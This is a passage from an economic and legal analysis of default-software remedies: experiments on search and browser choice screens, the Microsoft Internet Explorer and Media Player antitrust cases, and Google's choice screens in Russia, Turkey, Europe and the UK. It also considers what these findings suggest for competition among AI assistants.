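In a January 2025 version of the study, Allcott and colleagues estimated that active choice added 1.1 points, compared with 1.2 in the later version. They put Bing's share without any obstacles at 26%, later revised to 24%, and Google's loss from the delayed choice screen at 16.7 points, later revised to 15. The revised estimates make remedies based on experience look slightly weaker, but still far stronger than a choice screen alone.

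All of these simulations hold the companies' behaviour fixed, and an experiment with a few thousand volunteers is too small to make the companies react. Google could show fewer advertisements or redesign its pages to keep people, which the researchers expect would shrink the effects. People who found they liked Bing might tell their friends, which would enlarge the effects. Bing might improve if it had more users to gain, or show more advertisements if every new computer would bring it users anyway.

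### An experiment on phones

Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, in *Competition by Design*, describe an experiment that extends this work to phones. They use Shortcuts, Apple's tool for automating tasks, to change the default search engine on people's own iPhones, and measure use from the Safari browsing history that participants export. Allcott and colleagues had to ask people to change the setting by hand, which is less like a regulator's remedy or a factory default.

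There are 15 groups, six on computers and nine on iPhones. Aside from the control groups, some participants must change their search engine and keep the new one for at least seven days, while others must change it but may switch back immediately. Others must choose a search engine but can pick their current one. Another group receives information about DuckDuckGo and encouragement to try it. On some iPhones, a Shortcut makes DuckDuckGo the default.

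Three of the iPhone groups see a choice screen, or "ballot". The basic version lists Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. The second puts Google last, and the third leaves it out. Comparing the first two would show how much Google's position on the list matters. The third would show how many people want Google enough to go into the settings and restore it.

The experiment has two phases. In the first, the researchers record people's normal behaviour and then make the change. In the second, after a delay, they check whether the change lasted. In both phases they also ask people for their opinion of each search engine. If people think better of an alternative after using it, Google's lead in their opinion comes partly from their lack of experience with its rivals, and giving those rivals more data would do little to change that. Kandula and colleagues wrote the paper in September 2025,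 while they were still collecting data, so it describes the design but reports no results.

The seven-day rule is probably the most useful part for policy. It resembles the paid Bing trial, but it covers several rivals and applies on the device where people do much of their searching. If people who had to keep a new search engine for a week stayed with it more often than people who could leave at once, that would support remedies that give users some experience with an alternative before they choose.

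### What the design of a choice screen changes

The order, length and timing of a choice screen could each affect what people pick. Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can browser choice screens be effective?* with about 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland. Participants set up a realistic simulation of a Samsung phone or a Windows computer, then used its browser to look up answers for a quiz.

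The control group saw no choice screen and got the manufacturer's usual default, Samsung Internet or Microsoft Edge. The other four groups had to pick a browser. "More information" in the table means an explanation of what a default browser is, followed by a list that showed descriptions, star ratings and the number of reviews.

| Browser picked | 12 browsers, little information | 12 browsers, more information | 5 browsers, more information | The same 5, but shown on first opening the browser |
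|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Internet or Edge | 11% | 11% | 11% | 19% |
| Chrome | 62% | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| Firefox | 20% | 20% | 22% | 20% |
| Opera | 3.2% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| All others | 4.9% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Timing made the biggest difference. The last two groups saw the same screen, but one saw it during set-up and the other only after tapping the icon of the browser already on the device. Showing the screen later raised the preset browser's share from 11% to 19%. People in the later group were also about twice as likely to expect to drop the browser they had picked, so the delay seems to have led some of them to pick a browser they didn't really want.

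The timing matters for assistants because the Digital Markets Act calls for the prompt at the user's "first use" of a search engine, browser or virtual assistant. A screen that appears after someone has already opened Gemini by holding down the button would resemble the late version.

The order of the list also affected choices. Chrome's share fell about 7 points, from around 63%, when it appeared fourth instead of first. Samsung Internet's share on the phone halved, from 15% to 7.5%. Position had less effect on the computer, where the browsers appeared side by side instead of in a column. A phone maker that could put its own assistant at the top of a list would therefore gain several points without hiding any alternatives.

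More information had a smaller effect than the report's summary implies. The share of people who picked Chrome, Edge or Samsung Internet fell from 73% to 70%, but Akesson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' full sets of choices. Listing five browsers instead of 12 mainly hurt the small ones, which appeared less often.

The comparison with the control group is less direct because people without a choice screen didn't pick a browser, so the researchers asked everyone which browser they expected to have as their default after six months on the device. Of the people who had used a choice screen, 98% expected to keep the browser they had picked, while 49% of the control group expected to keep the preset one. That 49% is far more than the 11% who picked the preset browser when given a choice during set-up.

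Most of those who would leave the preset browser chose Google's Chrome. People who saw a choice screen were only 13% less likely to expect to be using Chrome, Edge or Samsung Internet. The screen stopped the manufacturer from deciding the default, but most people still ended up with another very large company's browser.

Participants were setting up an imaginary device and reporting what they expected to do, so they may have been too sure that they would stay or leave. In the control group, 29% of those who expected to switch said they were uncomfortable changing a default. However, 84% of participants said they had put in as much effort as they would in real life, and excluding the rest did not change the results.

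Many people also misunderstood what they had chosen. After picking a browser, 74% believed they had also picked a search engine. Only about half knew that tapping a link in an email opens the default browser, even though some had just read an explanation. People in the group given little information spent about 13 seconds on the choice. An assistant may be harder to explain in that time, because the screen would have to show whether the choice covers the button, the wake word or both.

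In terms of the theory, the screens got people's attention but left their beliefs about the alternatives mostly unchanged. People in the control group had heard of 4.4 of the browsers on average, and the more informative screens raised that number by about 0.1. About 60% of people picked a browser they already used.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, commissioned and paid for the experiment, and two of the four authors were its employees. It has an obvious interest in the conclusion that choice screens work, and in the suggestion that regulators keep the browsers of Google, Apple, Microsoft and Samsung out of the top position. As safeguards, the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and were free to publish whatever the results. The report also states that market shares "did not change hugely".

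There is also some evidence from real devices. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, estimates that the EU's browser choice screens raised Firefox use by 113% on Apple's mobile devices and 12% on Android. These are percentages of Firefox's own use, so they don't show how much the market as a whole changed.

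### Why the forecasts differ so much

DuckDuckGo predicted a much larger effect in 2020, arguing that Google could lose 20% of the mobile search market if more people could pick their search engine from a menu, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020). DuckDuckGo was then urging the US Justice Department to require such a menu, so it had commercial and political reasons to predict a large effect.

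The 20% figure is more than ten times the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues expect from a choice screen on Chrome, whether 20% means percentage points or a fifth of Google's share. The 20% is for phones and a menu of several search engines, while the 1.3 points is for computers and a choice between two. A menu that includes DuckDuckGo could attract people who care about privacy and would never pick Bing. But it would have to attract a huge number of them to explain the difference, and Google's share of mobile searches in Europe hardly moved in the first years of its choice screen there.

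How many users a default loses to a choice screen depends on whether people would have picked it anyway. In the browser experiment, a choice screen took away most of the preset browser's users, but few people would pick the presets, Samsung Internet and Edge. Nearly everyone would pick Google on Chrome, at least until they have spent two weeks with something else, so the browser result supports DuckDuckGo less than it first seems to.

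In both experiments, a forced choice moved people towards the product with the strongest reputation. Edge and Samsung Internet users switched to Chrome, some Bing users switched to Google, and Google's users stayed with Google. To predict the effect of a choice screen, a regulator could start by asking people which product they think is best and checking whether it is already the default.

### Would assistants behave like search engines?

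By that reasoning, a choice screen for assistants might lead more people to switch than one for search engines. Gemini is the default on new Galaxy phones, but Google estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT far more, so many people who saw both on a list would probably pick ChatGPT. A lesser-known assistant such as Perplexity would be in a position closer to Bing's, and might gain little unless people had a reason to try it first.

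A trial period might work less well for assistants than it did for Bing. Someone who tries a new assistant for two weeks compares it with one that may have years of information about them, and might switch back for that reason even if the new one would eventually suit them better.

People might also notice a bad assistant sooner than a bad search engine. When the researchers reversed the order of Bing's results, they detected no clear effect on how many people kept using it. A message sent to the wrong person is harder to overlook. If so, fewer people would keep using an assistant that makes such mistakes simply because they weren't paying attention.

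Use was also easier to measure in the search experiments than it would be in an experiment on assistants. Only 6.6% of participants in the study by Allcott and colleagues made more than a tenth of their searches outside their default search engine, so a change of default was nearly the same as a change in use. People often use several assistants side by side, so researchers couldn't infer use from the default. To measure the effect of a remedy, they would have to record requests across the button, the wake word, the separate apps and the assistants inside email and messaging, which is much harder than logging searches in one browser.

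## The record of the Microsoft remedies: Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player

Experiments on defaults run for weeks or months, while the cases against Microsoft ran from the 1990s to 2014. The cases concerned two programs that came with Windows, the browser Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player. An American court let computer makers hide the browser. The European Commission ordered Microsoft to offer an edition of Windows without the media player, and Microsoft later agreed to ask European users which browser they wanted.

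### How much distribution did for Internet Explorer

In January 1996, Netscape's Navigator had more than 80% of browser use and Internet Explorer had about 5%. By the late summer of 1998, each had about half, according to the findings of fact by the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Jackson had to decide how much of this change came from Internet Explorer itself and how much from the way Microsoft distributed it.

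By late 1996, Internet Explorer had improved enough that the average user could see no significant difference between it and Navigator. But its growth sped up months before the release of version 4.0, the first to beat Navigator in many reviews, and an internal Microsoft review called even that version "fundamentally not compelling".

A comparison between internet providers gives better evidence. In the 1990s many people got their browser from their internet provider. Microsoft gave some providers a place on the Windows desktop, and in return they promoted Internet Explorer and limited their distribution of rival browsers. AOL, the largest provider, agreed in 1996 that rival browsers would make up at most 15% of the browser copies it distributed. Judge Jackson compared the browsers used by different providers' subscribers, using records of which browser displayed each advertisement.

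| Subscribers of | Internet Explorer's share, January 1997 | August 1998 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers with no restrictions | about 20% | about 30% | 10 points |
| All providers | 22% | 49% | 27 points |
| AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, with the strictest terms | 22% | 87% | 65 points |

Microsoft's own research found a similar gap. At the end of 1997, Internet Explorer accounted for over 60% of browser use among subscribers whose internet provider had made it the default, and under 20% among other subscribers.

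All these groups could get the same Internet Explorer, so its quality can't explain a difference of 55 points. Some of the difference may come from who chose AOL, since its users tended to be less experienced. AOL also built Internet Explorer into its software, so using Navigator took them extra effort. Still, the groups started at almost the same level, so their tastes alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

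The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the tie to Windows than it first seems, because Windows came with Internet Explorer whichever provider a person used. Among subscribers of the unrestricted providers, the tie, the improvements and a price of zero together added only about 10 points in 19 months. Judge Jackson likewise thought that including the browser with Windows had probably helped, but that it did not stop computer makers from supplying Navigator, which remained in greater demand well into 1998. According to another part of the findings on the U.S. Department of Justice site, Microsoft's executives worried that a good, free, well-promoted browser would not draw enough people away from Netscape unless they also limited Netscape's distribution.

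In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choice*, the economists Bresnahan and Yin (2010) tried to separate the effects of distribution and quality statistically. They found that distribution with new computers affected which browser people chose, and whether they used the latest version, more than technical improvements did. According to *Channels vs. Superior Product* (2006), a blog post about an interview with Yin, distribution mattered about twice as much as technical progress for how fast browsers spread.

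*Standard Setting in Markets* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2004) attributes Netscape's defeat to distribution combined with rapid growth in the number of people online. Microsoft did not need to convert many Navigator users, because newcomers soon outnumbered them and often took the browser that came with their computer or internet connection. In the second half of 1997, 57% of new users had Internet Explorer and 39% had Navigator.

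Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in the draft paper *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, studied 5,556 people who used Internet Explorer on Windows in the late 1990s. Only 40% had the newest version, and the strongest predictor of having it was whether it had probably come with their computer. Among those asked whether they had the newest version, 44% were wrong, which is not much better than guessing. In the draft's estimates, not knowing about new versions kept people from upgrading far more than the trouble of downloading them did.

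That result is preliminary, and it concerns versions of one browser rather than a choice between brands. But it fits what Allcott and colleagues later found for search engines, where inattention mattered a great deal and the effort of switching hardly at all. It also supports Judge Jackson's decision to give no weight to a survey cited by Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee. In the survey, Navigator's share held steady through most of 1997, while the advertising records showed a fall from 75% to 56%. One of the judge's reasons was that many respondents seemed not to know the answers.

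### Letting computer makers hide Internet Explorer

American courts can condemn a tie per se, without asking what harm it did in the particular case, or they can apply the rule of reason and weigh its harm against its benefits. Judge Jackson had found Microsoft's tie illegal per se, but in June 2001 the appeals court set that finding aside and sent the claim back for a trial under the rule of reason (U.S. Department of Justice, 2001).

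The appeals judges noted that nearly every other seller of operating systems also included a browser, even those with no market power. Such companies have no reason to combine two products unless doing so makes the package better or cheaper. A built-in browser could also help other software developers, who could count on every machine having its functions. The judges concluded that courts knew too little about software to assume that the harm outweighed these benefits, but they did not decide that the benefits were greater. They confined this reasoning to software platforms like Windows.

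Microsoft still lost on a related claim. The appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly by, among other things, forbidding computer makers to remove Internet Explorer from the desktop and taking the browser off the list of programs that users could uninstall. The court left open whether the tie itself was legal. The government dropped the tying claim a few months later, so no court ever resolved the question.

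Within two weeks of the ruling, Microsoft (2001) announced that computer makers could remove the icons and menu entries for Internet Explorer from the forthcoming Windows XP and from earlier versions. The final judgment of November 2002 made this binding. It came from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which also ruled on Gemini in 2025. The judgment also allowed computer makers to display a rival's icons, have a rival browser start automatically in place of Microsoft's, and set it as the default. Microsoft could not retaliate by changing a maker's terms, and it had to charge makers according to a published price list. Windows could not rearrange a maker's icons without asking the user, and it could not ask until 14 days after the computer was first started.

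Internet Explorer stayed on the computer throughout. Computer makers and users could hide it, but Microsoft did not have to remove its code from Windows (CRN, *Highlights From The Microsoft-DOJ Ruling*).

The judgment did not produce a visible shift to other browsers. By most counts Internet Explorer had more than 90% of browser use in the years just after the judgment, and Netscape's share had dropped from over 70% to under 1% within a few years, according to Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*. Some computer makers eventually used their freedom to install other browsers. Sony, for example, began putting Google's Chrome on some of its computers in 2009. But most people who left Internet Explorer downloaded another browser themselves.

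The result was weak partly because the remedy arrived too late for Netscape, and partly because permission to promote a rival is worth little to a company that earns more by promoting the default. AOL, for example, agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 and could have stopped promoting Internet Explorer at the end of that year. Its executives told the board that replacing Internet Explorer with Netscape's browser would move the browser market from about 50/50 to 65/35 in Netscape's favour. But AOL kept Internet Explorer, mainly because Microsoft would otherwise have removed it from the Windows desktop, where AOL had gained about 970,000 subscribers in a year.

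The 2002 judgment banned this kind of exchange, in which an internet provider gets a place on the desktop for holding back rival browsers, but by then such exchanges had already helped Internet Explorer win. The judgment may have done more for later rivals, since Microsoft could no longer punish a computer maker for working with them, but there is no good way to measure the effect of preventing retaliation. The judgment expired in May 2011 (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft's Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends*, 2011).

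### Windows without Media Player

The European Commission went further than the American court and ordered unbundling, though of Windows Media Player rather than Internet Explorer. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 90 days to offer an edition of Windows without Media Player. The Commission feared that a player present on nearly every computer would become the standard for music and video regardless of its quality. It had evidence that use of Media Player was growing even though reviewers rated other players higher.

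Microsoft called the new edition Windows XP N. The order required this edition to work as well as ordinary Windows and barred Microsoft from offering a discount to customers who took Windows and the player together. But Microsoft could still sell ordinary Windows. The order did not require the N edition to be cheaper, and Microsoft charged the same price for both.

Almost nobody bought the N edition. Microsoft reported in April 2006 that it had sold 1,787 copies in Europe, about one for every 20,000 of the 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP sold over the same period. No large computer maker had chosen to install it.

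Buyers had little reason to choose the N edition. It cost the same as ordinary Windows, which had all the same features and also included Media Player. Buyers could install RealPlayer or any other rival on either edition. The N edition would appeal only to someone who wanted Media Player gone, and even that person could buy ordinary Windows and not use Media Player.

Computer makers had even less reason to want the N edition. Many video files would not play on a new machine with it unless the maker found and tested another player. If a rival was willing to pay to have its player installed, the maker could install it on ordinary Windows.

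A hypothetical example shows how a lower price for the N edition would have changed a computer maker's choice. Suppose a rival will pay the maker €2 per machine to include its player alongside Media Player, or €3 to make it the only player. Installing the N edition then earns the maker an extra €1 per machine. If one buyer in 50 phones to complain about missing features, and each call costs the maker €60, the calls cost an average of €1.20 per machine, so the maker is better off with ordinary Windows. If the N edition also costs €5 less, the maker earns €4.80 more per machine by installing it and will probably do so.

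The obvious repair would have been to require a discount on Windows without Media Player, but a regulator would have had to invent the amount, because nobody sold the player separately. Microsoft said that customers paid nothing extra for it, which would make the right discount zero. The American appeals court had met the same difficulty with Internet Explorer. Before a trial court could decide whether Microsoft had bundled the browser's price into Windows, it would have to resolve conflicting findings on whether any part of the Windows price was for the browser.

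Buyers could choose Windows without Media Player at the same price as Windows with it, and that option failed. The sales figures don't show that people liked Media Player, since millions of buyers of ordinary Windows may have used another player, though the remedy gave them no new reason to do so. Nor do the figures show what would have happened if Microsoft had sold only the N edition in Europe. Each computer maker would then have had to choose one or more players, and rivals could have competed to be included. A phone sold without Gemini, next to an identical phone with Gemini at the same price, would probably sell no better than the N edition did.

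In January 2009 the Commission objected to Microsoft tying Internet Explorer to Windows. Microsoft first proposed selling Windows 7 in Europe without a browser. It then agreed to offer a choice screen instead, which the Commission accepted on 16 December 2009 (EUbusiness, *Commission decision on Microsoft's new web browser Choice Screen*, 2009).

### The browser choice screen

From March 2010, Microsoft sent the browser choice screen through Windows Update to computers in the European Economic Area, Croatia and Switzerland. The screen appeared only where Internet Explorer was the default browser, so people who had already switched to another default did not see it. Unlike many later choice screens on phones, it reached people on computers they already owned.

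The screen offered 12 browsers at first. It immediately showed the five most used, which were Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome, Opera and Safari, but people had to scroll to see the other seven. Microsoft had planned to list the browsers alphabetically but changed to a random order within each group after criticism. Its first method of shuffling them was faulty, so some browsers appeared in certain positions more often than others until Microsoft fixed it.

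For a small browser, being off-screen probably mattered more than its place in the random order. Six companies whose browsers were hidden petitioned for text or a symbol to show that there were more than five browsers. Microsoft declined to make the change.

The list also had fewer real alternatives than browsers. Half of the 12 browsers used Trident, the engine Internet Explorer used to display web pages. Someone who picked a small browser such as Avant to get away from Microsoft would still have been using Microsoft's engine, much as a person can change AI assistants and keep the same underlying model.

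Picking a browser on the choice screen led to a download, which the user still had to install. The Commission counted 84 million downloads through the screen by November 2010, and Opera reported a rise in downloads soon after the launch. Downloads don't measure continued use, because people can download a browser, try it once and go back to the old one.

*Active Choice vs. Inertia* (Vasquez Duque, 2023) estimates the screen's effect on use by comparing the change in Internet Explorer's share in Europe with the change in similar developed countries without the screen. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect. The data come from StatCounter, which counts page views on a large number of websites. With the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the comparison, the screen lowered Internet Explorer's share by at most about two percentage points.

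Vasquez Duque's 2025 paper repeats the exercise with all countries that were high-income in 2010, using their shared browser trends to estimate how browser use in Europe would have developed without the screen. The result is almost the same, a loss of 2.1 points over the first year, with an error range of 0.6 to 3.6 points. Vasquez Duque treats two points as the most that a choice screen achieves, which is a little too firm given that range.

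The estimate also covers only the first of the nearly five years the screen existed. People who bought new computers in later years saw the screen too, and small yearly effects could have added up. But Microsoft showed the screen to users of all existing computers in the first year, so much of the effect would probably have come early.

Two points is tiny next to the effect in the browser experiment by Akesson and colleagues, in which only 11% of people picked the preset browser. But those people were setting up an imaginary new device, while the Windows screen interrupted people who had been using Internet Explorer, often for years, and then required them to install any new browser they chose. The Windows screen also left out the people most interested in other browsers, because they had already changed their default. Vasquez Duque objects to such experiments more generally, arguing that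 people pay attention to a choice screen when looking at it is the task and much less when it keeps them from using their computer.

### Fourteen months without the screen

Microsoft left the choice screen out of Windows 7 Service Pack 1, an update released in February 2011, so the screen disappeared from some European computers. The Commission later dated the failure from May 2011 to July 2012. In December 2011, Microsoft reported to the Commission that the screen was in place, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Investigated for Possible Non-Compliance with Browser Commitments*. Microsoft called the omission a technical error. In March 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million.

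The error is a natural experiment because it removed the screen from some computers for reasons unrelated to people's opinions of their browsers. If the screen had been making people download Firefox, downloads should have dropped while it was missing and recovered when it came back.

Harvey Anderson, Mozilla's general counsel, wrote in October 2012 that daily downloads of Firefox had fallen by 63%, to a low of 20,000, just before Microsoft restored the browser choice screen. They then rose by 150%, to about 50,000. A 63% fall to 20,000 implies roughly 54,000 downloads a day before the fall.

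The screen evidently caused downloads, since a slow loss of interest in Firefox could explain the fall but not the sudden recovery. The size of the recovery is a less reliable guide to the screen's normal effect, because people who had missed the screen for up to 14 months then saw it within a short time. The number of downloads before the fall may also have included some of the initial rush, when Microsoft showed the screen to everyone who already had Windows.

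Mozilla estimated that it had lost six to nine million downloads, or 14,000 to 21,000 a day. That is plausible given the final gap of about 30,000 a day, since the gap would have widened as more people got the faulty version. The estimate fits less well with the number of people affected. The Commission put that number at 28 million Windows users when it opened its investigation, which would mean that 21% to 32% of them would have downloaded Firefox. By the time of the fine it had lowered the number to 15 million, which raises the share to 40% to 60%. In the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, about 20% picked Firefox. Firefox was more popular in 2011, but hardly popular enough to reach 40%, so Mozilla probably overestimated its loss.

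The choice screen could have mattered even though nobody noticed for 14 months that it was gone. Tech Policy Press' *Choice Screen Fever Dream* concludes instead that it was probably irrelevant, but people who never saw the screen couldn't miss it, and a browser company would see only a gradual decline in downloads, which it could easily attribute to competition from Chrome. The long silence does show how poorly the Commission was checking, since it seems to have relied on Microsoft's own reports.

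Mozilla's figures can be reconciled with Vasquez Duque's estimate because the EU had about 500 million inhabitants. Even if nine million different people had downloaded Firefox and all of them had kept using it, they would have made up less than 2% of the population and a somewhat larger share of people online. A choice screen can therefore increase a small company's downloads considerably while barely changing the market.

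### Why Internet Explorer declined

Internet Explorer lost most of its users during the years of the choice screen and just after, but its share was falling nearly everywhere, including in countries where Microsoft never showed a screen. Vasquez Duque estimates that the screen explains about two percentage points of the fall in Europe in the first year. European officials took some of the credit for the decline, and in 2019 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, cited Europe's experience as evidence that choice screens could promote competition.

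Chrome explains much more of Internet Explorer's decline in Europe than the choice screen does. Google launched Chrome in 2008, and StatCounter's figures for Europe show its share rising from about 5% to nearly 15% in the year to December 2010. Firefox's share stayed roughly flat over the same year, but it overtook Internet Explorer, mainly because Internet Explorer was losing users to Chrome. In North America, which had no choice screen, Chrome had reached about 13% by the same month. Since Chrome grew at a similar pace there, the European remedy can't have been the main cause of its rise.

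It is harder to say whether people moved to Chrome because it was better or because Google promoted it heavily, including on its own search page. *The rise of Chrome* attributes the shift to a probable mix of technical and marketing reasons. Comparing regions can't separate the two, since Google offered the same browser everywhere and advertised it widely.

The move to phones also lowered Internet Explorer's share, partly without anyone switching browsers on their computer. Suppose Internet Explorer has half of all browsing on computers and none on phones. If a third of browsing moves from computers to phones, its share of the total falls from 50% to 33%. This probably explains a good part of the later decline in counts that combine all devices. It explains little of the early decline because, according to StatCounter, phones still accounted for less than a tenth of web use at the start of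 2012.

Vasquez Duque concludes that people are less passive than the case for choice screens assumes, since they left Internet Explorer whether or not anyone prompted them to. That is true of those who left, but Internet Explorer kept a large share of users through years of poor reputation, and many of them may never have considered an alternative. Its slow decline fits a mix of users who were paying attention and users who weren't.

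The choice screen showed Opera and Chrome to the same people, in the same randomly ordered group of five browsers. Chrome went on to become Europe's leading browser, while Opera lost share in the long run. Their results differed despite equal placement because Google could keep recommending Chrome whenever people searched the web, and Opera had no comparable way to reach them.

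## The record of choice screens for search engines and browsers on phones

Regulators have also tried these remedies on phones, mainly against Google. For years, a manufacturer that wanted Google's app store on its Android phones also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser. Authorities in Russia, Turkey, the EU and Japan have intervened since 2017. Google's share of searches on phones fell by more than ten percentage points in Russia and in Turkey, but by less than one in Europe, according to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025).

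### What each intervention changed

Russia's choice screen appeared in 2017, after an investigation by the country's antitrust authority. It listed Google and two Russian search engines, Yandex and Mail.ru. All Android users got it, including people who already had a phone, as Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) explained in an early version of their study. Google also had to end its exclusive agreements with phone makers and let them install rival search engines.

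Turkey regulated Google's contracts with phone makers instead of requiring a choice screen. In September 2018 the Turkish Competition Authority, acting on a complaint from Yandex, fined Google about 93 million lira and ordered it to rewrite those contracts. Google could no longer license Android on the condition that phone makers made it the default search engine or put only its search box on the home screen. The order, which Decarolis, Li and Paternollo translate in their online appendix, also barred Google from using money or other incentives to get the same result. In May 2020 Huawei made Yandex the default in its own browser and in the home-screen search bar of phones that ran Huawei's app services, so buyers of those phones got Yandex without choosing it.

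Google introduced choice screens in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) after the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion in July 2018. From April 2019, a screen in the Play Store listed five search engines and, separately, five browsers. People could download as many as they liked, and then saw instructions for changing the default themselves. In March 2020 Google replaced this with a screen that appeared during set-up and changed the default for them. Google at first auctioned places on the new screen, then made them free in September 2021.

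The Digital Markets Act introduced new screens in March 2024. They covered both browsers and search engines, and the requirement applied to Apple as well as Google. Japan followed under its Mobile Software Competition Act, with Google's screens due from December 2025, according to Google's *The choice screens* (2025).

| Intervention | Who saw a screen | What the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2017 | All Android users | Default search engine |
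| Turkey, 2018 | Nobody; phone makers chose the default | The home-screen search bar and other access points, if the maker gave them to a rival |
| Europe, April 2019 | People opening the Play Store for the first time after an update | No defaults; it only downloaded apps |
| Europe, March 2020 | People setting up a new Android device, except Google's own Pixels | Search box on the home screen, and Chrome |
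| EU search screen, March 2024 | People setting up any new Android device, or using Chrome on Apple devices and computers | Search box (Android only), and Chrome |
| EU browser screens, March 2024 | On Android, mainly people with new devices; on Apple devices, people opening Safari after a software update | Default browser, which opens links from other apps |
| Japan, December 2025 | People with new or existing Android phones, or using Chrome on other phones (search screen only) | Default search engine and, on Android, default browser |

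### Google's losses in Russia, Turkey and Europe

Decarolis and colleagues compared the change in Google's share in each place with the change in countries without an intervention, the same approach Vasquez Duque used for Microsoft's screen. This approach assumes that, without the intervention, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

The European data run from April 2016 to January 2022, and the comparison countries were European countries outside the European Economic Area. Besides market shares, the researchers used data on phone shipments, phones in use, app downloads and auctions for ads next to search results. Google's advertising revenue fell significantly in Russia and Turkey and hardly at all in Europe.

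The estimates changed between versions of the study. The 2023 version put Google's loss at under two points in Europe, seven in Russia and 12 in Turkey. The published version puts it at under one point in Europe and over ten in Russia. The gap between Europe and both Russia and Turkey is therefore well established, but the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

Yahoo's result suggests how large the error in the smaller estimates might be. Yahoo never won a place in Google's auctions, so the auctioned screen had no obvious way to help it. Yet when Decarolis and colleagues estimated the effect on each rival separately, Yahoo appeared to gain a tenth of a percentage point. An error of that size is trivial next to Google's losses in Russia and Turkey, but a noticeable part of its loss in Europe.

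### Why Europe's screen did so little

Europeans had no well-known alternative to Google. Before the choice screen was added to phone set-up, Yahoo had about 0.6% of mobile searches in Europe, Bing 0.3%, DuckDuckGo 0.2% and Yandex 0.1%. Their combined share would have had to nearly double for Google to lose one percentage point. Yandex, by contrast, was already familiar in Russia and had a strong presence in Turkey. Vasquez Duque adds that politics may have helped it in Russia, where some people saw it as a national champion.

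The appendix by Decarolis and colleagues includes a simple model of how familiarity, reach and quality combine. In their model, each person the remedy reaches compares Google with the one rival they know best. The rival's share is then

N × P × (½ + a / 2r)

N is the fraction of people the remedy reaches, and P is the chance that this rival is the one they consider. The rival's advantage over Google, a, includes its quality and the benefit of having more users, so it is negative for a weaker product. The last term, r, measures how much people's tastes differ.

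As a hypothetical example, suppose r is 1, a screen reaches 20% of people, and half of them would consider a rival whose advantage is −0.8. One in ten of those who consider the rival will choose it, giving it 1% of the market. If the screen reached everyone, the rival would get 5%. If 90% of people also considered the rival and its advantage were −0.7, it would get 13.5%. Because the factors multiply, a better-known rival gains more from each additional person who sees the screen.

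The 2023 version of the study used the European data to simulate showing the screen on every Android device and, separately, always listing the strongest rival in each country, which the auctions often failed to do. Each change would have cut Google's share by about three points. These figures may be too high, because the same version gave a larger estimate of the screen's actual effect than the published version did.

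Google later made something close to the second change. When it stopped charging for places on the screen in September 2021, the strongest rival became much more likely to appear, but Google's share did not fall in response. Decarolis and colleagues also found that Ecosia and Yandex gained slightly less in countries where they were in the top five on the screen, and concluded that a top-five place gave the two search engines no boost.

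That is weak evidence against the simulation, since the data end four or five months after the change and only people setting up a device saw the new list. If about 20% of phones show a screen each year, as in the UK, fewer than 10% would have shown the new version by then. Even if many of their owners had switched, overall market shares would barely have moved.

Payments also help explain why similar kinds of unbundling had different results in Europe and Turkey. From October 2018, phone makers in Europe could license Google's app store without Search or Chrome for a fee, but Google offered them payments that offset the fee if they installed Chrome and promoted its search engine. Market shares didn't visibly change, and Decarolis and colleagues suspect that the payments gave phone makers enough reason to keep installing Google's apps. In Turkey, Google could not pay for exclusivity, and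 Huawei switched.

Huawei, however, needed alternatives to Google's apps anyway, because American export restrictions had by then cut its new phones off from them. A manufacturer on good terms with Google might have kept Google Search even under the Turkish order. Turkey's result shows how much usage can shift when a default changes, but it is weak evidence of how often unbundling will lead manufacturers to change one.

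The American judgment on Gemini resembles the European arrangement more than the Turkish one, because Google is still allowed to pay manufacturers to install its assistant. But Gemini has a much better-known rival in ChatGPT than Google's search engine had on the European screen.

### How many people saw a screen

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has published the best figures on how many people these screens reach. British users still get the choice screen that Google added to device set-up in 2020, because the Digital Markets Act does not apply in the UK. About 20% of all Android devices in use in the UK show it in an average year, according to the CMA's *Consultation*. In 2024, about 40% of devices able to show the screen did so.

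The choice screen reaches few people, mainly because it appears only when they set up a phone, and they keep their phones for years. At least 27% of Android users had owned their phone for three years or more. The UK screen also doesn't appear on Google's Pixel phones, or in Chrome on computers and Apple devices. If a screen reached 20% of users in a year and 5% of them picked a rival and kept it, Google's share would fall by at most one percentage point that year.

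In every month since April 2020, a large majority of those who saw the screen picked Google, though the CMA withholds the exact percentage. The CMA reports that people picked rivals on the screen more often than Mac users, who see no such screen, had changed Chrome's search engine themselves. The two groups differ in other ways, but this suggests that the screen prompted a few people to choose a search engine they wouldn't have looked for.

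A person who picks a rival on a choice screen can still go on using Google out of habit. On Android devices in the UK, the home-screen search box, Chrome and the Google Search app each handle between one and five billion queries a month. Picking a rival changes the search engine in the first two and installs the rival's own app, but the Google Search app stays on the phone and still searches Google. Circle to Search also keeps using Google, but it handles fewer than 100 million queries a month.

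Low reach can explain a slow start better than a small effect after several years, because the number of people who have seen a choice screen grows as people replace their phones. Yet by early 2024, after four years of screens at set-up, Google's share of mobile searches was higher in the EU than in the other rich countries Vasquez Duque used for comparison. More reach would probably have increased the effect, but the lack of a rival that people knew and wanted looks like the bigger obstacle.

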